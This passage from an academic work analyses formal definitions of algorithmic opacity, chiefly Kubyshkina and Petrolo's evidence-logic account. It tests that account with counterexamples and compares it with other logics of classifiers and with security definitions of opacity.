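Humphreys' definition does not specify what counts as knowing or which elements are relevant. Kubyshkina and Petrolo specify both for algorithms. They start from a textbook description of an algorithm as a procedure that takes input values and produces output values, so they treat the input, the procedure and the output as the relevant elements. They replace knowledge with "epistemic justification", roughly the kind of good reason that knowledge requires. On their definition, an algorithm is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent lacks justification for at least one of the three elements.

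Kubyshkina and Petrolo focus on justification because of a problem in defining knowledge. Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier showed that someone can have such a belief by luck. A standard example is a person who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. To exclude such cases, Kubyshkina and Petrolo look closely at the justification, as Durán and Formanek did in *Grounds for trust* when they read Humphreys' "does not know" in terms of the steps of a justification. But Kubyshkina and Petrolo's definition no longer mentions truth.

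Their example is a neural network that recognises faces. Input opacity arises when a user doesn't know which images the developers trained it on. Procedure opacity arises when the user has never heard of a convolution, the operation in some of the network's hidden layers. Output opacity arises when the network's answer conflicts with what the user believes, for instance when the network classifies two photographs as showing different people but the user knows they show the same person.

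### Worlds, evidence sets and scenarios

Kubyshkina and Petrolo state the definition in logic by adapting a system from van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit's *Evidence Logic*. The system belongs to modal logic, which describes what people know and believe in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be. One of them is actual, but the agent may not know which.

Suppose a bank buys its loan software from a vendor, and an employee wonders whether the software uses the formula in the manual. The smallest useful model has a world v where it does and a world w where it does not. The logic represents a piece of evidence by the set of worlds it leaves open. The manual gives the employee the evidence set {v}, and a colleague who says the vendor has switched formulas gives her {w}. She may have either of these, both or neither. *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief*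 (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2011) introduces evidence sets with the same four cases. She always has the uninformative set W, which contains every world. No evidence set is empty, because a single piece of evidence never contradicts itself. But evidence can be false, so an evidence set need not contain the actual world.

If the employee has evidence from both the manual and the colleague, she cannot accept all of it. The logic therefore groups evidence into scenarios. In a model with finitely many worlds, a scenario is a collection of evidence sets that share at least one world, where adding any other evidence set would leave no world common to them all. The employee has two scenarios, one containing W and {v} and the other W and {w}.

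The logic has three operators, with these truth conditions at a world w:

- Kφ is true if φ is true in every world of the model.
- □φ is true if the agent has, at w, at least one evidence set in which φ is true throughout.
- Bφ is true if, for each scenario, φ is true in every world that all its evidence sets share.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo use K for inputs, □ for procedures and B for outputs. With a for the input, α for the procedure and p for the output, Ka means that the agent knows the input, □α that the agent has evidence for the procedure, and Bp that the agent believes the output. The letter α is true in a world if the procedure belongs to that world. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the definition becomes:

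opaque = ¬K(input) ∨ ¬□(procedure) ∨ ¬B(output)

Their model of a transparent algorithm has four worlds, w, v₁, v₂ and v₃, and one evidence set, which contains all four. The letters a, α and p are true in every world, so Ka, □α and Bp all hold and the algorithm is transparent.

One opaque model adds the evidence set {w, v₁, v₂} and makes α true only in v₁. The input is still the same in every world, so Ka holds. The two evidence sets overlap and form a single scenario, whose shared worlds are w, v₁ and v₂. The output is true in all three, so Bp holds. But both evidence sets contain worlds without α, so □α fails and the algorithm is opaque. There are two further models: in one, only the input lacks justification, and in the other, only the output does. The three models together prove that an agent can lack any one of the justifications while having the other two.

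The three operators are not equally demanding. As van Benthem and Pacuit point out, whatever is true in every world is also believed and supported by evidence, but an agent can have evidence without belief, or a belief that no single piece of evidence supports. The input therefore has to meet the strictest standard. K does not depend on evidence. If the employee reads an applicant's form, she gains an evidence set with only that form in it, but she doesn't "know" the input as long as the model contains a world with a different form. She knows it only if we delete the other worlds, an operation that van Benthem and Pacuit call a public announcement and use for sources that the agent considers infallible. Kubyshkina and Petrolo do not explain why someone should need infallible information about the input but only one piece of evidence about the procedure.

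Requiring only one piece of evidence is a low standard. The employee who has information from both the manual and the colleague has evidence for and against α, yet still passes the test for the procedure. Kubyshkina and Petrolo accept this because someone may have evidence that a procedure applies in one context and not in another. That makes sense for a general question about where a formula is used, but less sense when the employee wants to know which formula produced a particular score.

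### False disclosure

The definition can be tested with two small models that are not in Kubyshkina and Petrolo's paper. In the first, the vendor's manual describes the three-parameter formula, but the software uses a different one that also counts the applicant's postcode. The employee trusts the manual, has the applicant's form, and believes the software's verdict that this applicant will not repay. In fact the applicant would repay.

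The model has the worlds w and v, and w is the actual one. At w the employee's evidence sets are W and {v}. The input a is true in both worlds, and the procedure α and the output p are true only in v. The conditions work out as follows:

- Ka holds, because a is true in both worlds.
- □α holds, because α is true throughout {v}.
- Bp holds, because the only scenario consists of W and {v}, which share only v, and p is true there.

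The algorithm is therefore transparent to the employee under this definition, even though it does not run the disclosed procedure and its output is false. A vendor could meet the definition by telling the employee convincing lies about the procedure and the output.

Van Benthem and Pacuit give an example with the same two evidence sets, in which the agent has evidence for something false. This is harmless in their logic because they want to describe agents that evidence can mislead. It becomes a problem only when having evidence is enough for transparency.

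The definition gives the right verdict if we replace α with β, the formula that includes the postcode. β is true only in w, and neither evidence set lies within {w}, so □β fails and the algorithm is opaque, as it should be. One could argue that we ought to use β because α is not this software's procedure, but the definition doesn't require that choice. Kubyshkina and Petrolo assign letters to an algorithm once, for all worlds, and in the opaque model above their own α is absent from the actual world.

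A better repair is to count only true evidence. In *Stratified Evidence Logics* (2019), an evidence set justifies a claim only if it contains the actual world. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) similarly defines knowledge as "correctly justified belief", which requires true evidence. Under this rule, the employee's set {v} no longer counts because it leaves out w. The other set, W, includes a world where α is false, so □α fails and the algorithm is opaque.

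This rule also rules out beliefs that are true by luck, which were the reason for focusing on justification. Suppose the manual describes an old version of the software, and the version now installed happens to use the same formula. The employee is right about the formula only by luck, like the person who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. She would pass if we required only that α be true, but she fails if we require true evidence, because the manual's evidence set contains only worlds with the old version.

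*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) treats mistakes similarly. In its logic, a person can be ignorant of a truth by being wrong about it or by considering it neither true nor false. The deceived employee is wrong about β, so she would count as ignorant of how the software works.

We should not extend the demand for truth to outputs, however. If the toy loan model's risks are accurate, about one in five people with a score of 0.794 will repay. The output "will not repay" is false for them, but that doesn't make a three-parameter formula opaque to the engineer who wrote it.

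### The unconvinced user

The other test model shows the opposite error. It again has the worlds w and v, but the agent's only evidence set is W. The input and the procedure are true in both worlds, and the output is true only in w, the actual world. The agent could be the engineer looking at the honest loan model. She has the form and knows the formula, but isn't convinced that this applicant will fail to repay. Ka and □α hold, but Bp fails because the only scenario leaves both worlds open and p is false in v. The algorithm is therefore opaque to her under the definition, although she knows exactly how it works and its output is correct.

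This is a false positive, and it doesn't depend on an odd feature of the model. In Kubyshkina and Petrolo's own model of output opacity, the agent also knows the input, has evidence for the procedure and fails to believe a true output. Their user who recognises the same person in two photographs has found a mistake that someone who understood the network perfectly would also find. And if disbelief is a form of opacity, people can remove it by believing outputs without good reason.

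We could avoid the false alarm by reading p as "the software labels this applicant high risk" instead of "this applicant will not repay". The engineer can calculate the label, so she believes p. But the face-recognition example would then no longer count as output opacity, because the user can see the network's output. The condition would fail only for people who do not know the output, such as an applicant whose bank never shows them their score.

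If we keep the original reading, the third condition seems to be about trust. An employee could meet it by having the evidence of reliability that Durán recommends, but the software would still be opaque to her because she would lack evidence for the procedure.

### Why the logic does not explain scale

A published network with a trillion parameters should be opaque to an engineer. Kubyshkina and Petrolo's 2022 logic represents the whole network by a single letter, α, just as it does the formula with three parameters. To classify the network as opaque, we have to choose evidence sets that make □α fail, but we could equally well choose sets that make it hold. The model therefore includes our judgment that the network is too large, but does not derive it from the network's size. Petrolo and colleagues later criticised this logic as "overly idealized" and lacking a representation of an AI system's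 inner structure.

Adding the structure does not help by itself. Suppose we replace α with a letter for each parameter and let the usual laws of mathematics hold in every world. The network then produces the same output in every world with the published parameters and a given input. However many parameters there are, an agent who knows them and the input therefore automatically knows the output, how it would change if one pixel were darker, and whether any possible input would produce a particular mistake.

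This is the problem of logical omniscience. In standard modal logics, agents know everything that follows from what they know. K and B both work this way, so an agent who believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ also believes ψ, however long the derivation is. The objection, as Klassen (2015) puts it, is that this gives agents abilities far beyond what humans display or what is physically realisable.

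The operator for evidence is a partial exception. Van Benthem and Pacuit think an agent has to do some work to combine evidence, so in their logic, having evidence for each of two claims doesn't imply having evidence for both together. But this exception doesn't help with scale. Suppose three colleagues each tell the employee one parameter of the loan formula. None of her three evidence sets establishes the whole formula, so □ fails for the three parameters together. If she instead downloads a trillion parameters in one file, her single evidence set establishes all of them and everything that follows from them. The smaller model is therefore opaque to her while the larger one is transparent, because the number of sources matters in this logic but the amount of information in each doesn't.

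Van Benthem and Pacuit acknowledge "a whiff of epistemic closure and logical omniscience" in their models. This arises because the models represent evidence as sets of worlds and ignore how it is worded. "The digit reader has these weights" and "the digit reader has these weights and reads this badly written 4 as a 9" are true in exactly the same worlds, so evidence for one is evidence for the other, even though a person might need 28 hours of multiplication to get from the first to the second.

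### Logics for agents with limited time

Van Benthem and Pacuit suggest adding a logic of awareness and inference where such differences matter. In an awareness logic, each agent has a list of the statements they are aware of and explicitly knows only statements on that list. An engineer could then know the weights without knowing all their consequences. But someone has to write the list, so for a large network we would again be stipulating the result.

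Other logics attach a cost to evidence. Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge on a Budget*, object that most epistemic logics treat evidence as free, although people and machines spend time, memory, energy or money on it. In their logic, a formula can express that evidence for a claim is available within a given budget. If an agent can get one piece of evidence at cost *a* and another at cost *b*, it can get both for at most *a* + *b*.

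This would let us derive some cases of opacity due to scale. Suppose reading a parameter takes one second, there is no faster source, and the limit is an eight-hour day, or 28,800 seconds. The loan model takes three seconds to read. The digit reader, with 10,285 parameters, also fits within the limit. A network with a trillion parameters exceeds it by a factor of more than 30 million. We still have to choose the limit and the time per parameter, but the size of the model then determines whether it counts as opaque.

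Majer and colleagues also use separate budgets for finding evidence and for finding objections to it, which suits the case of the deceived employee well. In an afternoon she may find nothing that contradicts the manual, but an auditor with a month could run the software on two forms that differ only in the postcode and discover that the manual is wrong. Knowledge also requires true evidence on their account, so the employee would not know the procedure even within her smaller budget.

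*Stratified Evidence Logics* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and colleagues) counts pieces of evidence instead. One of its examples is finding a round trip that visits every point in a road network exactly once. A single successful route shows that such a trip exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every possible route, and ten points allow 181,440 of them. Similarly, a regulator can prove that a model uses place of birth with two loan forms that differ only in that entry, but no single pair of forms can prove that the model never uses it.

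Both logics count the resources needed to gather evidence but not those needed to reason from it. If an agent has the resources to get evidence for one claim, and a second claim follows from the first, the same resources are treated as enough to get evidence for the second. Someone who has spent three hours reading the digit reader's weights is therefore treated as having evidence for all its answers without any further work. Klassen's logic comes closer to filling this gap because it tracks the effort an agent spends on drawing conclusions, but he thinks it needs a better notion of effort. A satisfactory account of scale would probably have to count the effort of both reading and reasoning.

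### Which input?

Kubyshkina and Petrolo use "input" in two ways. When they discuss face recognition, input opacity concerns the training images and how the user's image relates to them, and they say explicitly that it is not about a single image the user inserts. But in their logic, the letters for inputs stand for data inserted into the algorithm, and Ka means that the agent is aware of the algorithm's inputs.

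The employee knows what is on the applicant's form but has never seen the training data, which consists of past applicants' records. She has what she needs if the loan model's input is the form, but the model is opaque to her if its input is the training data. The two readings also lead to different results for COMPAS, since Loomis could see his own answers but not the data used to develop the tool.

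The textbook description of an algorithm suggests a solution, because machine learning involves two algorithms. The learning procedure takes the training data as input and outputs the trained model, which takes a form as input and outputs a risk. We can apply the definition to each algorithm separately and ask whether the employee has justification for its input, procedure and output. The 2023 version of the definition instead moves the training data from the input to the procedure.

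### The definition and the nine forms

The following verdicts take the definition as Kubyshkina and Petrolo wrote it, without the repairs.

| Form | Does the definition count the case as opaque? | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Yes. Loomis has no evidence for how COMPAS weighs his answers. | Procedure (¬□) |
| Missing skill | Yes, if having evidence for a formula includes understanding it. | Procedure (¬□) |
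| Scale | Only if we stipulate that nobody has evidence for so large a procedure. | Procedure (¬□) |
| Foreign representation | Doubtful. A person can follow every step of the digit reader. | Procedure (¬□), if any |
| Training history | Yes, if the input is the training data. | Input (¬K) |
| Link to the world | No. The biologist knows the mutations and the tree, and believes the prediction. | None |
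| Dependence on others, lost knowledge | Yes. Nobody left at the company knows how the COBOL program works. | Procedure (¬□) |
| Missing tools or resources | Only if we stipulate that the auditor lacks evidence for the procedure. | Procedure (¬□) |
| Change over time | Not if the employee knows Tuesday's formula and believes its output. | None |

Whether missing skill counts as opacity here depends on an informal remark. Kubyshkina and Petrolo explain that having evidence for a procedure means understanding a particular way of producing an output from an input. An applicant who cannot read the published loan formula lacks this understanding. But the formal condition requires only a suitable evidence set, which the published formula would seem to provide. The remark doesn't settle the case of the digit reader either, since someone who can do the multiplications understands a way of getting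 from the image to the answer, even though they can't say what the hidden units detect.

The definition does not capture link opacity because it covers only an algorithm's input, procedure and output, and the biologist has justification for all three. Requiring a better justification for the prediction would not change this. A tree that has been right about thousands of patients already gives the biologist excellent reasons to believe its prediction, but it does not show the underlying biological mechanism.

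The definition misses changes over time for a different reason. Its wording applies at a particular time, and the logic does not include times. On Tuesday, the employee may have full justification for the new formula's input, procedure and output, and still be unable to say why the score is no longer 0.794. If the change makes her doubt the new score, the output condition fails, but it fails because of her doubt and not because she lacks an explanation.

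The definition separates forms of opacity somewhat better than Humphreys' does, because it identifies the part of the algorithm for which justification is missing. It can distinguish a bank that withholds its training data from one that withholds its formula. But it represents secrecy, lack of skill, a COBOL program that nobody understands any more, and a network that we stipulate is too large to read all as ¬□α. A regulator therefore cannot use the definition to choose between remedies for these cases.

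## The same definition applied to classifiers

In 2023, Petrolo and colleagues kept the wording of the definition but replaced Kubyshkina and Petrolo's logic, because its single letters cannot show how an algorithm's input, procedure and output are connected. A classifier, for example, checks each photo for certain features and gives it a label. To describe this, they used first-order evidence logic, which keeps the worlds and evidence sets and adds a domain of items (here photos), predicates for the items' properties, and the quantifier ∀ ("for every").

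### The three conditions

Petrolo and colleagues use some words in an unusual way. Their "parameters" are the features a classifier takes into account, and their "hyperparameters" are the weights it gives them. The input is the photos to be labelled, the procedure is the training set and the trained model, and the output is the labelled photos.

For a photo a, let F(a) be the correct description of its features. If a photo matches only the first of three features, F(a) is P₁(a) ∧ ¬P₂(a) ∧ ¬P₃(a). Let R(a) mean that the classifier's process takes a, with these features, to a result for the target, which is the property the classifier looks for. An agent then has justification for

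- the input, if ¬K¬F(a) holds for every photo a in the input, so that she does not rule out the correct description of any photo;
- the procedure, if ∀x □R(x) holds, so that for every possible photo she has evidence that the process works in this way;
- the output, if ¬B¬R(a) holds for every photo a in the input, so that she does not disbelieve the result.

The operators K (knowledge), □ (evidence) and B (belief) have the same truth conditions as before. R(x) is shorthand for R(x, ±P₁(x) ∧ … ∧ ±Pₘ(x), T(x)), which is not strictly a formula of first-order logic because first-order predicates apply to items, not to formulas.

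The 2022 definition required the agent to know the input and believe the output, but the current one only requires her not to rule them out. The earlier version wrongly counted the honest loan model as opaque to an engineer who understands it but isn't convinced that a particular applicant will fail to repay. She doesn't disbelieve the output either, so under the current definition the model is not opaque to her.

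### A cat and a dog classifier

Petrolo and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes photos of dogs from other images by the form of the head, the form of the nose and the length of the whiskers. In a photo of a cat, *a*, the head matches what the classifier associates with dogs, but the nose and whiskers do not. Another image, *b*, matches on all three features.

In their model of a transparent classifier, the agent is in world w, and the only other world is w′. Her evidence sets are {w, w′} and {w′}. In w′, both photos have the right features and R is true of both. The conditions work out as follows:

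- Input: F(a) is true in w′, so she does not rule it out.
- Procedure: {w′} is one of her evidence sets, and R is true of both photos throughout it.
- Output: her only scenario consists of both evidence sets, which share only w′. R(a) is true there, so she does not disbelieve it.

They then describe an agent for each way of failing. One is convinced that a cat's head cannot match a dog's, so she lacks justification for the input. Another has evidence of how the classifier treats the cat but not of how it would treat a wolf, so she lacks justification for the procedure. A third sees the classifier label the cat a dog, which contradicts her own belief, so she lacks justification for the output.

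The wolf example shows what the quantifier adds, since evidence about a hundred photos is not evidence about every possible photo. But the order of the symbols makes this condition weaker than it looks. It requires some evidence about each photo, ∀x □R(x), rather than one piece of evidence about all of them, □∀x R(x). The first implies the second in standard possible-worlds models with the same items in every world, but Tanaka (2021), in *An extension of Jónsson-Tarski representation and model existence*, notes that this inference fails in models of the kind that evidence logic uses. Someone who heard about each photo from a different person could therefore meet the condition without any evidence of a general rule.

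### Passing by knowing nothing

The definition has three defects that Petrolo and colleagues do not discuss. The most basic is that an agent can meet two of its conditions by knowing nothing. Suppose she has never seen the photo or heard of the classifier. Her model has one world where F(a) and R(a) are both true and one where both are false, and her only evidence set contains both worlds. She doesn't rule out F(a) or disbelieve R(a), so she counts as having "justification" for the input and the output. The classifier is opaque to her only because she has no evidence for the procedure.

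The input condition is even weaker than this suggests, because it can never fail if the model includes the actual world, as van Benthem and colleagues assume. An agent "knows" only what is true in every world of the model. F(a) is true in the actual world because it is by definition the correct description, so nobody can know that it is false. Petrolo and colleagues make the condition fail by using a model that omits the actual situation. The cat's head matches in their story but in neither of the model's worlds. They suggest that the agent may be unaware that the classifier looks at heads, but someone who has never thought about heads hasn't ruled out a match.

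In any model with finitely many worlds, an agent who meets the procedure condition also meets the output condition, so the output condition is redundant. Suppose the agent has an evidence set throughout which R(a) is true. Some scenario contains this set, and in a finite model the sets in a scenario share at least one world. R(a) is true in that world, so the agent does not disbelieve R(a). Van Benthem and colleagues prove more generally that in finite models nobody disbelieves a claim for which they have evidence.

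Petrolo and colleagues write that the three kinds of justification can in theory be missing independently. That was true of the 2022 logic, which had separate letters for the procedure and the output. In the 2023 logic, the output condition can fail alone only in infinite models with very odd agents. For example, an agent might have infinitely many reports that an unknown number is at least 1, at least 2, at least 3, and so on. Any finite selection of these reports can be true together, but no number fits them all. No world then fits the agent's only scenario, so she believes everything, including contradictions. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017) describes a later version of evidence logic in which beliefs are always consistent.

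The agent who sees the cat labelled a dog is not a counterexample. R(a) is false in both worlds of Petrolo and colleagues' model of her, so she has no evidence for the procedure either. The formula also doesn't fit the example very well, because someone can accept that the process led to the label "dog" and still think the label is wrong.

### Evidence from a rumour

The definition relies mostly on the procedure condition, but a single piece of false evidence can satisfy that condition, as in the 2022 logic. This can happen in Petrolo and colleagues' own transparent model. They leave open how the classifier works in w, the agent's actual world, because they consider this inessential to the example. Suppose that in w the classifier relies on grass rather than heads, noses and whiskers, because most of the dogs in its training photos stood on lawns. R is then false of both photos in w. The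 agent's evidence set {w′} could come from an invented post in an online forum.

She still meets all three conditions, since each depends only on what is true in w′. So the classifier is transparent to her under the definition, although she is wrong about how it works. The predicate for the target also applies to the cat in w′, so, taken literally, she believes that the cat is a dog.

Counting only evidence sets that contain the actual world helps here, as with the bank employee whom the vendor deceived. This leaves {w, w′}, and R is not true throughout that set, so the classifier is opaque. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* includes an operator of this kind, meaning that a claim follows from all of the agent's true evidence taken together. The operator would also handle the case of the three colleagues who each report one parameter of the loan formula, because it combines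 their reports. However, it can't be defined from knowledge, belief, evidence and plausibility, so the logic would need a new symbol and new axioms. The agent also can't tell which of her evidence is true, so a classifier could be transparent to her even if she couldn't confirm that it was.

### "For all" or "for some"

The remaining defect is in the final definition, which combines the three conditions. As printed, a classifier is opaque if this formula holds for all photos a in the input:

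K¬F(a) ∨ ¬∀x □R(x) ∨ B¬R(a)

(The printed formula lacks the R in its last part, which looks like a misprint.) An agent who fails the test for even one photo lacks justification for the input, but under this definition the classifier is opaque only if something fails for every photo.

Suppose an input consists of two photos, the cat a and the dog b. The agent is convinced that a cat's head cannot match, so F(a) is false in both of her worlds. F(b), R(a) and R(b) are true in both worlds, and her only evidence set contains both worlds. The formula holds for the cat because K¬F(a) is true, but it does not hold for the dog because all three parts are false. The agent therefore lacks justification for the input, but the classifier is not opaque to her.

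Replacing "for all" with "for some" fixes this, because the cat alone then makes the classifier opaque. The change is also logically necessary, since the negation of "every photo passes" is "some photo fails". The mistake is easy to miss because the worked example has only one photo in the input, which makes "all" and "some" equivalent.

The input condition has a similar slip. Petrolo and colleagues say it requires one world in which the descriptions of all photos are correct, but their formula allows a different world for each photo. Someone who is sure that one of two descriptions is wrong, but doesn't know which, satisfies the formula but not the explanation.

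The two-photo example relies on R(a) being true in worlds where the cat lacks the features in F(a). The printed definitions allow this, but it is hardly what R is supposed to mean. If we forbid it, the agent has no evidence for R(a), and the classifier is opaque whether the definition uses "all" or "some". But then anyone who meets the procedure condition also meets the input condition. In finite models, the three-part definition would reduce to one condition, that the agent lacks evidence for the procedure.

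### What the paper left open

Petrolo and colleagues again postponed a completeness proof and a comparison with the forms of opacity that Burrell, Creel, Boge, and Facchini and Termine describe. They do not seem to have finished either. Members of the group have since worked on trustworthiness instead. *A possible worlds semantics for trustworthy non-deterministic computations* (Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2024) connects the group's earlier results on that subject with modal logic. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) studies whether a system stays trustworthy when developers train the same model on different data, or a different model on the same data.

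The comparison would probably have been disappointing, because the new logic has less inner structure than its vocabulary suggests. Petrolo and colleagues list the training set, the weights and the mathematical function as parts of the procedure, but the formulas have no separate symbols for them, only R for the whole procedure. In the digit reader, the features would be the pixels, which anyone can check, and the hidden units that nobody can describe would be part of R. The logic also uses the single symbol R for both a network with a trillion parameters and a list of three rules, so it still does not explain why scale matters.

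The definition now separates kinds of opacity less well. Because the training data count as part of the procedure, it no longer distinguishes a bank that withholds its training data from one that withholds its formula.

Petrolo and colleagues also mention Sergei Artemov's justification logic as a possible alternative. In that logic, the formula t:φ means that the term t is the agent's justification for φ, and logicians can reason about the structure of t. Van Benthem and colleagues describe their own approach, which has no such terms, as coarser. Since a long derivation needs a long term, justification logic might capture scale, which evidence sets cannot.

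### How far the completeness proofs reach

A completeness proof already existed for the 2022 logic, in which "opaque" is only an abbreviation. In 2012, van Benthem and colleagues gave axioms for a language with the same three operators and proved them strongly complete, meaning that anything that follows from a set of premises in every model can also be derived from those premises. One axiom allows the agent to add anything she knows to any piece of evidence.

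Their proof is indirect because scenarios are hard to control. They first replace scenarios with arrows from each world to the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs. Standard methods can build such a model from any consistent set of formulas. They then turn this model into an ordinary evidence model by copying its worlds, and show that the same formulas remain true.

For the language with quantifiers, Tanaka gives a new proof of a result by Horacio Arló-Costa and Eric Pacuit, a complete set of axioms for □ and ∀ when every world contains the same items, as in Petrolo and colleagues' models. This covers the language of the procedure condition, but not K, or B as defined by scenarios. There seems to be no published proof for □, ∀, K and B together. The method of copying worlds might extend to them, because it changes the worlds but not the photos.

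Such a proof would not improve the definition. Van Benthem and colleagues give a complete system for models in which the sets in each scenario share a world, as they do in all finite models. This system includes the axiom □φ → ¬B¬φ. In a first-order version with this axiom, one could derive the output condition from the procedure condition, which would prove the output condition redundant.

### Other logics of classifiers

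Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, treat a black box as a set of classifiers that an agent cannot tell apart. They define a classifier as a function that assigns a label to each input. One operator in their logic means that something holds for every input to the actual classifier. Another means that it holds for the actual input under every classifier the agent considers possible. If the agent considers only one classifier possible, that classifier is a white box.

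Their example is a conference that automatically accepts or rejects papers based on whether they are significant, original, clear and anonymous. An author knows only three rules: a paper with all four features gets in, a paper that isn't anonymous does not, and adding a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection. There are 65,536 ways to accept or reject the 16 possible combinations of features, and 19 of them obey these rules. If the author learns that every original, anonymous paper gets in, only six remain. The number of remaining possibilities is a natural measure of how opaque the system is, which the definitions based on evidence sets don't provide.

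Liu and Lorini also show how opacity can prevent an explanation. Suppose the paper is significant, original and anonymous but unclear. One possible classifier accepts it because it is original and anonymous, and another because it is significant and anonymous. No minimal reason is right for both classifiers, so the author can't know why the paper was accepted. When the author knows the classifier and there are finitely many inputs, there is always a minimal reason the author can know.

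Liu and Lorini have proved a set of axioms complete for this logic, which Petrolo and colleagues' logic still lacks. But this logic covers fewer kinds of opacity. An engineer who has all the weights of the digit reader knows which function it computes, so the logic classes it as a white box. It classes a published network with a trillion parameters the same way. The logic therefore covers opacity that comes from secrecy, but not opacity that comes from scale or unfamiliar representations. It also cannot describe a deceived user, because the agent always considers the actual classifier possible.

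Primiero's group in Milan has developed calculi for programs whose outputs are partly random. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) describes these programs as "possibly opaque" but defines trustworthiness, not opacity. In its calculus, one can record that 100 tosses of a coin gave 30 heads and compare this with the expected share. At a five per cent error rate, a fair coin should give roughly 40 to 60 heads, so this one fails. The method needs only the program's outputs, not access to the program itself, much like the evidence of reliability that Durán recommends. *A Typed Lambda-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (2023) also relies on outputs and leaves the formal representation of black boxes for later work.

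*A Strongly Normalising System of Dependent Types* (Genco, 2024) supplies that representation. A transparent program is an ordinary expression that one can evaluate step by step. An opaque program is an "oracle constant", a symbol with no parts, whose result comes from a function outside the calculus. This result can depend on everything around the symbol, so an oracle can imitate a system that learns. The distinction is clear, but it doesn't refer to any agent, and whoever writes the program has to decide beforehand which parts are oracles. A secret formula with three parameters and a network too large to understand could both be oracle constants, and the notation would not distinguish them.

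## Opacity as what an observer cannot infer

In computer security, opacity is usually desirable. Users of a location service may want to hide that they are in a clinic, and voters want to hide how they voted. Kuize Zhang credits the security definition to a 2004 paper by Laurent Mazaré. Bryans, Koutny, Mazaré and colleagues extended it in *Opacity generalised to transition systems* (2008) and applied it to anonymity and a simple voting system.

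On this definition, a secret is opaque if every run in which it holds looks to the observer like some run in which it does not. A run is one complete way the system can behave. Anyone who applies the definition has to supply the possible runs, the secret, and what the observer sees of each run. If φ is the set of runs in which the secret holds and O(r) is what the observer sees of run r, the condition is:

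φ is opaque if, for every r in φ, there is an r′ outside φ with O(r′) = O(r)

*Quantifying Opacity* (Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas, 2013) gives an equivalent definition, which groups together runs that look the same to the observer. The secret is opaque if no group lies entirely inside φ.

Schoepe and Sabelfeld, in *Understanding and Enforcing Opacity*, give the example of a program that publishes a user's coordinates, except that for anyone inside a clinic it publishes a fixed point outside, (100, 200). "The user is in the clinic" is then opaque, because a user who really is at (100, 200) produces the same output. But if the program publishes (5, 5), observers can infer that the user is not in the clinic. If this must also be hidden, Schoepe and Sabelfeld require symmetric opacity, which protects both the secret and its negation. The program can achieve this by publishing a random point outside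 the clinic for users who are inside.

An older security standard, noninterference, forbids confidential data from influencing anything the observer sees. A lender with a secret formula could never meet this standard, since every decision depends on the formula. Opacity lets the lender reveal some things as long as the observer cannot infer the particular fact the lender wants to hide.

### A lender's cut-off

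Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose credit score is at or above a secret cut-off, a whole number from 600 to 700. It accepts an applicant with a score of 640 and refuses one with 620. If the two applicants compare scores and decisions, they can infer that the cut-off is from 621 to 640, which leaves 20 of the original 101 possibilities. They now know that the cut-off is above 620, but "the cut-off is above 630" is still opaque to them, because it is true for ten of the remaining cut-offs and false for the other ten.

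This verdict applies to a single run. If the cut-off had been 650, the lender would have refused both applicants, and they could have inferred that it was above 630. Schoepe and Sabelfeld prove that a secret is opaque in a system exactly when it is opaque in every run, so this one is not opaque in the system as a whole. That standard is right for a security engineer, who wants no leaks at all, but the single-run version suits applicants better, because a lender that revealed its secret once in a thousand cases would not count as opaque under the system-wide standard.

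For the same reason, a system that is not opaque in this sense is not necessarily transparent. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) compares opacity with diagnosability, which engineers require when they want to detect faults. A fault is diagnosable if an observer can always infer, within a limited time, that it has occurred. This is closer to what people want when they ask for transparency. A secret that leaks in some runs but not in others is neither opaque nor diagnosable.

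Seven well-chosen queries are always enough to find the cut-off, because each reply can roughly halve the number of possibilities and 2⁷ = 128 is more than 101. Six are not always enough, since 2⁶ is only 64. After the replies to 640 and 620, five more queries can reduce the 20 possibilities to 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1. An observer who chooses the queries is active, but according to Yin most research assumes a passive observer, who only watches. A passive observer might see a hundred letters to people with scores above 700 and learn nothing about the cut-off.

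The lender could protect its secret by staying silent whenever a reply would reveal it. Suppose the applicants know that the cut-off is between 621 and 640, and someone with a score of 635 applies and hears nothing. An applicant who doesn't know the policy may think the letter got lost, but anyone who knows it can infer that the lender would have refused, so the cut-off must be above 635. Yin points out that such knowledge changes which runs count as possible alternatives. Even with a public policy, the lender could hide whether the cut-off is above 630 by ignoring every application with a score from 630 to 639, regardless of the cut-off.

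### How much the observer learns

The basic definition does not allow for degrees of opacity. "The cut-off is above 621" is also opaque after the first two replies, although it is true for 19 of the 20 remaining cut-offs. If all 20 are equally likely, the applicants can be 95 per cent sure of it. Lakhnech and Mazare (2005) likewise note in *Probabilistic Opacity for a Passive Adversary* that a secret can remain opaque to an attacker who is 99 per cent sure of it.

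Bérard and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of measure. The "liberal" kind is the probability that the observer becomes certain of the secret. It is zero exactly when the secret is opaque. Suppose all 101 cut-offs are equally likely and the observer sees the replies to 640 and 620. The observer becomes certain that the cut-off is above 630 when both replies are refusals. This happens for 60 cut-offs, so the measure is 60/101, or about 0.59.

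The "restrictive" kind measures how uncertain the observer remains about a secret that never leaks completely. Take the secret "the cut-off is between 631 and 640". If the lender accepts both applicants or refuses both, the secret is certainly false. If it accepts only the one with 640, the secret is false with probability 1/2. These three outcomes correspond to 21, 60 and 20 cut-offs. Bérard and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

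101 / (21/1 + 60/1 + 20/0.5) = 101/121 ≈ 0.83

The ordinary weighted average would be about 0.90. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to outcomes that leave the observer nearly certain, and it falls to zero if any outcome reveals the secret.

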